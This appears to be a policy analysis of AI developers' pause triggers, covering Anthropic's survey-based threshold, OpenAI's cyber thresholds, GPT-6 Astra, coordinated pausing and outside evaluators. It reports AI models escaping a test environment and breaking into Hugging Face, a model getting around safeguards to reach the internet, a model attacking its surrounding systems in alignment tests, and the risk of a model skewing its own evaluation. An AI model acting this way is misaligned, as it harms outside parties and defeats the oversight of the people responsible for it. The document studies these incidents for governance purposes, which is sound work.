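Some of the five people who gave the more worrying answers had also said things that seemed to contradict those answers. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR thought it would have been more accurate to report that 15 people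 put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

If Anthropic had promised to halt when a quarter of the respondents said yes, the first answers would have stopped development, but the corrected ones would not have. Following up on a confusing answer is reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more danger. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, though it thought staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. An agreement that used a survey could require the company to follow up with people who gave either answer, or to have someone outside the company do so.

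METR found a more serious fault in the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have chosen the same option, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" would not have ruled out a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work.

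METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the absence of credible reports, months after the release, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is useful for judging a decision afterwards, but that evidence comes too late for a trigger meant to act before release.

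thezvi reacted to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He described Anthropic as relying on impressions and ad hoc conclusions now that the formal tests said little, but he considered other companies' systems worse. Anthropic itself called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model and expected, with high probability, that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

Later the same month, Anthropic removed that threshold. A wish to avoid a halt is a poor explanation for the suspicious-looking timing, because the company already had the required security and had prepared a sabotage risk report to the standard required for the affirmative case. Admitting that the model had crossed the threshold would have placed little extra burden on it. However, the removal left the policy without its earlier warning point just as models were approaching it.

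Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. It did not think this was a significant risk with that model, but a model with hidden aims could influence its own score through such work.

### The claims of September 2026

By September, the companies were publishing direct measures of how much research AI was doing. Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborates" means that it does large pieces under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic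 measured.

In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. That same month, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to work on.

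These claims can all be true, even though they sound contradictory. For example, research would be about 1.8 times as fast as before if the 26% of the work Claude leads took a tenth of the time, the 64% on which it collaborates went one and a half times as fast, and the last 10% were unchanged. If the collaborative work went twice as fast instead, research would be about 2.2 times as fast. Claude would lead 26% of the work in both cases, so that share alone isn't enough to determine whether the pace has doubled.

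Doubling researchers' output may not double the speed of progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, progress may have sped up by less. If progress rose with the square root of researchers' output while computing power stayed the same, doubling their output would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Todd likewise concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

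Amodei's claim depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Under a strict definition, which excludes human involvement, it has not begun if no area of the work is fully autonomous. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* placed this step in the future without giving a date, and said that agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Under a looser definition, self-improvement is under way whenever a model helps to build the next one.

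The table shows what these claims would mean for six possible triggers, taking each company's statements at face value.

| Halt when AI ... | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leads a quarter of a developer's AI research | 26% at Anthropic | Halt |
| Does defined research tasks lasting a few days, under direction | OpenAI's research intern | Halt |
| Doubles researchers' output | Kwa's estimate, which colleagues dispute | Disputed |
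| Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | Claude and OpenAI's intern still work under people | Not shown |
| Doubles the pace of progress | No sustained doubling, according to Anthropic | Continue |
| Builds its successor without people | No fully autonomous area at Anthropic | Continue |

A worried developer would want a trigger near the top, and a sceptical one would prefer a trigger near the bottom. Both could say they had agreed to stop when AI "automates AI research".

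Triggers near the top would be easier to apply, but developers would still have to agree on how to measure them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Raj adds that the company plans to have independent evaluators verify key measurements. A developer near the limit could also ask staff to direct the model more closely, which would move some work from "leads" to "collaborates". This might improve oversight, or staff might only be approving the model's work more often.

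Waiting for one of the triggers near the bottom could leave little time to prepare. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work grew by the same factor over the next six months, the share would pass 90%. A forecast based on two measurements is weak, and the remaining work may be much harder to hand over. But developers who wanted months to prepare safeguards before AI led most of their research would have to start while its share still looked modest.

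## Whether developers with similar cyber results respond alike

Developers can be compared more directly on cyber capability than on biology or AI research, because in 2026 an outside body ran the same test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's written rules had two cyber thresholds, one of which required it to halt development, while Anthropic's had none.

### A simulated attack on a company network

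The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

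In the institute's later results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute found that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also thought that cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't keep its models below a cyber threshold just by not training them to attack networks.

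Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If two equally able models each made ten attempts and succeeded nine times in total, a particular one of them would lead by 6 to 3 or more about 18% of the time. If developers had agreed to halt when a model completed the attack in at least five of ten attempts, only the newer Mythos Preview would have triggered the halt. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would fall below that threshold in 38% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 30% would reach it in 15%. For its own simulated networks, OpenAI counts a model as passing if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview would have passed.

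The institute's network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. OpenAI's highest threshold concerns hardened targets, so even ten successes out of ten would not have shown that a model had reached it. The score also depends on how many tokens a model can use. The institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

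The models were also less evenly matched than the equal scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Using an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the April version was 7 months ahead of the recent trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some tests that people had used to compare the two models were too easy to show the difference between them.

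Epoch AI found a clear advance in turning known software flaws into working attacks, but was less sure of an advance in finding new ones. Anthropic's partners reported many more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### A restricted release without a threshold

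Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 as a product, and sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed. That is limited evidence that such cyber ability is harmless, because OpenAI had added safeguards to its models to block misuse.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
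|---|---|---|
| Completed the 32-step attack | 3 of 10 attempts; newer version 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Completed a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial system | Newer version 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lead over Epoch AI's trend | About 7 months (April version) | About 3 months |
| Developer's written cyber thresholds | None | High and Critical |
| Release | Partners in a security programme | Product launch with cyber safeguards |

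Williams and Freund note that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February, dropped its references to cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as a capability under "active assessment", without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced a model whose cyber capabilities it considered too dangerous for a general release.

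Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI, which had two. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards and allows a release once they are good enough, so the looser restrictions don't mean that OpenAI broke its rules. But nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, or cited the policy against the company if it had decided otherwise. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better still on cyber benchmarks, and the policy again had no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to judge the decision.

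### Two readings of OpenAI's High level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached the level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency by having a model attack 34 web applications three times each. The new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a difference of about three runs in 102. The new model also completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8, which added to the case for caution.

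Critics accepted the High classification but disputed whether OpenAI had met the requirements that came with it. OpenAI's framework requires models classified as High to have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by the company's own staff. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that the model lacked that ability.

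Both sides can cite the framework. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the cyber entry's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition. Another table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any field. OpenAI could say this applies only to models with long-range autonomy, and its critics could say it applies to every High model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. His reading is more natural, because a company looking up its duties would have found no mention of autonomy in the safeguard list.

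OpenAI's reading is also weak because the company applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out the cyber capability, but omitted the internal ones because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, and that its monitoring of staff use would not have been adequate for the report the framework describes. If it had treated doubt about autonomy the same way as doubt about cyber capability, it would probably have had to apply both sets of safeguards. A rule with two conditions therefore needs a standard of proof for each, or a developer can be cautious about one and lenient about the other.

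The dispute mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, had required large developers since January to follow their own published frameworks. Nolan reports that violations could bring fines in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the law's standard low, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. Enforcing such a law could lead developers to write clearer promises, but also to promise less.

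### The July incident and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the framework, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high".

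In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety experts thought this met the Critical threshold and should have led OpenAI to stop development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them, but he also saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited covered all levels of severity. One could also dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was a new kind of strategy.

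OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the level. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. The other, more capable model had not been released. Both had reportedly acted on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that nobody could say the models lacked autonomy. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

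The incident was stronger evidence of the models' ability than most tests, because they had attacked a real company. But it did not settle whether they had crossed the threshold, which depended on what words such as "hardened" meant and who got to interpret them.

### Astra from suspicion to release

GPT-6 Astra was the clearest test of the written trigger. OpenAI says this model had no part in the July incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The table shows what happened in August and September 2026. It mentions reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

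| Date | OpenAI's finding or decision | What stopped or continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Internal work on Astra stops where it does not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | It announces that it has paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks | Some work on Astra continues, much stays paused, and the largest planned training run is on hold |
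| 28 August | The new requirements for the large run are in place | The run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |
| 3 September | The rollout begins | Advanced cyber features are limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the Critical finding. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

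OpenAI did not set a score that would make a model Critical, and its framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A strict reader could doubt that a browser and an operating system are "many" critical systems, but this time OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It became the first company to declare that one of its models had crossed its own highest cyber threshold, which at least shows that a developer will sometimes report an unwelcome finding about a model it is about to sell.

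### What the trigger changed

The trigger mainly changed the conditions under which OpenAI developed and released Astra, and did not halt development as a whole. Some training and testing continued throughout August, and OpenAI restarted its large run for future versions of Astra four days before it declared the current version Critical. It found the safeguards sufficient the same day it made the declaration, so no new halt followed.

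This can be defended from the text. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the standards, and the company could argue that it did so when it adopted the stricter security requirements on 7 August. Work that met them could then continue while the rest waited, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. Elsewhere, the framework requires adequate safeguards during development, and pausing the tasks that fell short was a way to meet that requirement.

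The weak point is that OpenAI wrote the standards while already using them. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update. Its first Critical model came less than seven months after its first High one. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the tasks would have become about 2.7 times as long between OpenAI's two announcements.

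OpenAI's September announcement names two dangers that safeguards must cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It reports results for both but no pass marks. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its restrictions on cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, such as automatic filters and closer checks on risky accounts. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether it meets a Critical standard.

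OpenAI also controlled when it declared the capability. It took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the capability to declaring it, and by then the safeguards were in place. The tests needed time, and nothing suggests that the company delayed the declaration to avoid a halt. Still, a duty that begins with the declaration gives a developer a reason to delay it. A rule that required action while the capability was still in doubt would reduce this incentive, and OpenAI did begin to pause work on Astra at that stage.

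The new conditions also had drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power used to run it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Unlike a two-week pause, these drawbacks are ongoing, but the conditions let the company keep training and selling the model.

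One of the conditions is itself a small pause trigger. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule specifies a triggering observation, a deadline and a default action, none of which the Critical threshold has. It is easier to write because a false alarm only interrupts a task.

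OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its framework that lets it relax safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. This exception is narrower than the rival-based conditions in Anthropic's policy.

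By September, the two companies' releases looked more alike than their policies. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and defenders were to get wider access later. Anthropic had similarly started with selected partners in April. A company could be this cautious without written levels like OpenAI's, but those levels let critics ask in July, before OpenAI had said anything about Astra, whether it was keeping a specific promise.

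### Stops after incidents and after alignment tests

OpenAI's broadest stops in 2026 followed incidents. Right after the July incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it cited both the incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it said the two-week training pause was a response to the incident, meant to make its training systems more secure.

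OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident. According to Business Standard, an internal model had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and Brockman later cited the pause when arguing for a shared standard.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, this time after internal alignment tests, which examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In one such test of the first Astra, OpenAI gave models extremely hard cyber tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but then held back the next version, so a developer can't assume that good behaviour carries over from one version to another. A clean result also doesn't prove that the behaviour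 is absent, because a model that made no such attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%.

The table compares these stops with what OpenAI had published beforehand.

| Stop | Reason | Whether a published threshold called for it |
|---|---|---|
| Some work on Astra, from 7 August | Cyber tests and expert assessments | Partly: the Critical level, which OpenAI suspected but had not yet confirmed |
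| Two weeks of reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August | Mainly the July incident | Only if the models in the incident were Critical, as critics argued |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | Another incident | None that named such an event |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | No alignment score or level, only a general duty to have sufficient safeguards |

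OpenAI's framework supports its decision in the last case, but an outsider with the same test results could not have worked out from the framework that OpenAI had to make it. The framework's three main risk categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) all concern abilities, so bad behaviour alone cannot push a model over one of their thresholds. But once a model is rated High or Critical, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are good enough, and one argument it may use is that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra had cyber abilities like those of its predecessor and did poorly on alignment tests, that argument would have failed, and OpenAI would have needed other safeguards or a delay.

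The Preparedness Framework is weaker on incidents. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether they are sufficient. The review may lead to a pause, but the framework doesn't require a pause during the review. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific legal duties in places including the European Union, covers loss of control and incident response, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

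The stops of 2026 suggest that developers could write triggers based on incidents. For example, they could agree to stop training a model if it gains unauthorised access to the internet, and to resume only once they have fixed the cause. The sceptical developer B could sign without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because most companies would want to fix such a fault anyway. People would also argue less about whether the event had happened than about whether a model was Critical. The agreement would still have to exclude trivial cases, or B would have to stop training whenever a badly configured test let a model load a web page.

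An incident trigger takes effect only after a safeguard has failed, and in the July incident another company had already suffered a break-in by then. The trigger also depends on the developer noticing an incident and admitting it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's law, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. If a company had to halt after every escape it reported, it would have less reason to volunteer the next one, so such a trigger would need a legal duty to report incidents or an outsider with access to the company's security records.

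## Who should decide what a result means

In the cases so far, the developer decided what its own results meant. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". One remedy is to let an outsider decide. Another is to write down, before the test, what each possible result would mean, so that little is left to decide afterward.

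### A collective pause in five steps

*Coordinated pausing*, published in September 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, was the most detailed early plan for a shared decision. Under this plan, models are tested for dangerous capabilities, and a model "fails" when it shows one. Its developer then stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the result and do the same.

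During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and prepares controls on its use. Everyone resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that started the pause, so that the model has to do well on harder and more varied tests.

They don't specify what score counts as failing or which models count as similar. If "similar" meant the same design and training data, most rivals could continue, but if it meant the same general level of ability, all frontier developers would have to stop. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that wording is easy to agree with because it doesn't define the threshold.

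The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power to decide.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers comply | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract among developers | An auditor | Monitoring by rivals, and contractual penalties | The developers together |
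| Shared auditor | The auditor | Monitoring by the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but they consider the shared auditor a particularly promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. They thought METR was the only organisation that could serve as the auditor in 2023.

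Competition law is the obstacle that worries them most, though they say they are not experts in it. The European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. American law prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts there may not accept public benefit as a defence. They suggest that each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with its rivals, but a hesitant developer would then lose the assurance it most needs, which is that its rivals will stop too. Alternatively, an auditor could pass on the warning so that the developers never communicate directly.

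The companies' leaders took different views of the law in September 2026. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His remark covers improvements a company can make alone, and it doesn't establish that rivals could lawfully agree to stop training.

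A contract would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could continue development and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause. They also worry that a developer could release a different model from the one the auditor tested, and suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The leading developer could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind could do so to catch up.

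### Why a shared reading matters

Many developers would stop only if their rivals did. Before stopping, they would have to believe that a result meets the threshold and expect their rivals to agree.

Suppose a developer puts the conditional risk at 1.5%, with the same losses as before, 1 unit from a halt and 100 from a catastrophe. If everyone halts, the expected loss from catastrophe falls by 1.5 units. If the developer halts alone and removes only a fifth of the danger, it falls by 0.3. The developer will therefore halt only if it sees at least a 58% chance that all its rivals will too. Suppose it has four rivals, each with an 80% chance of deciding that the result meets the threshold. If they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is only 41%, so the developer carries on. The rivals can reason in the same way, so nobody halts even though each of them probably thinks the threshold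 has been met. A single ruling that binds all five would remove the doubt about whether the others will halt.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports a laboratory experiment on a related problem. They put students in groups of ten and let each student contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Half of each student's chips cost €0.10 each and the other half cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

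Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 in some groups, made little difference. But when students were uncertain about the threshold, they proposed ambitious targets, contributed far less, and almost always suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners each contribute 15 chips can prevent the loss by also contributing 15, at a cost of €6. Holding back would save the €6 but lose more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, plus the €0.05 payment, so a €1 chip costs the student more than it returns. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would like the others to contribute.

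Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often cooperated when the range was small but rarely did once it passed a certain width. With the first experiment's payoffs, buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Reducing uncertainty may therefore have little effect until the uncertainty falls below some level, and then have a large effect.

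These experiments are limited evidence of how companies would behave. The students played for small sums, had equal resources and knew the odds exactly, while AI companies are few and unequal, deal with one another for years and can sign contracts. More basically, the students were uncertain where the danger lay, and with an agreed test score, developers would know where they must stop but still not where catastrophe begins. The score would work like a known threshold only if crossing it brought a definite loss, for instance if all of a developer's rivals were released from the agreement when it ignored the trigger.

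### A dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on a number and then disagreed for years about how to measure it. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they promised not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country monitored the other's tests with distant seismometers, which record the size of the tremor and not the yield. To get from one to the other, seismologists used a formula of the form

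m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend partly on the geology.

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and could fit the formula to them. But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion of the same yield produced a larger magnitude. If b is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.35 too low, an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons appears to be about 440 kilotons.

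From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists thought the government had not corrected its estimates enough for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) found the estimates for both countries' tests consistent with the limit after allowing for measurement error. The two sides could largely agree on the size of the tremors, and nobody disputed the limit, but they disagreed about how to convert tremor size into explosive yield. Two AI developers may similarly agree on a model's test score but disagree about how capable the model is.

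Under the 1974 treaty, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of some past explosions, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratifying it, partly because of doubts about verification, which the data might have eased. The two governments broke the deadlock in August and September 1988 by jointly measuring one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. At each site, the visiting scientists placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a yield without the disputed formula. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for larger planned tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

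Several conditions made this possible. A yield is a physical quantity with a true value, and scientists had a second, more direct way to measure it. Each side had the same access to the other's site. The rock did not change between explosions, so a correction that worked for one would help with the next. By then, 14 years after signing the treaty, the two governments had also come to want an agreement.

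AI tests in biology are partly similar. Question sets are cheap and indirect, like the distant seismometers, while a controlled laboratory trial is more direct, like the cable. Developers could test several older models both ways and agree on how to convert one kind of result into the other. But a new model may improve more at answering questions than at guiding laboratory work, so the conversion could go out of date with each generation. Tests of AI research ability have no obvious equivalent of the cable, because a joint experiment could settle which tasks a model completes but not whether it has doubled the pace of progress.

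The two governments also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty a year would not count as violations, though they could be grounds for consultation. This made the limit easier to accept for a side that could not predict its yields exactly. Developers that cannot predict their models' scores might want a similar margin.

### What outsiders may do now

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Amodei wanted these embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they would check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". He thought companies would find it easier to set common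 standards if such evaluators could verify them.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

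OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

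Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her and reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the task most relevant to a pause trigger.

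The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it. Kumari's *US AI accord* observes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method.

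On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

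The table shows what these arrangements would mean if an outsider concluded that a model had met a pause trigger.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Publish its conclusion, subject to narrow redactions | Nothing in the announced terms requires a halt |
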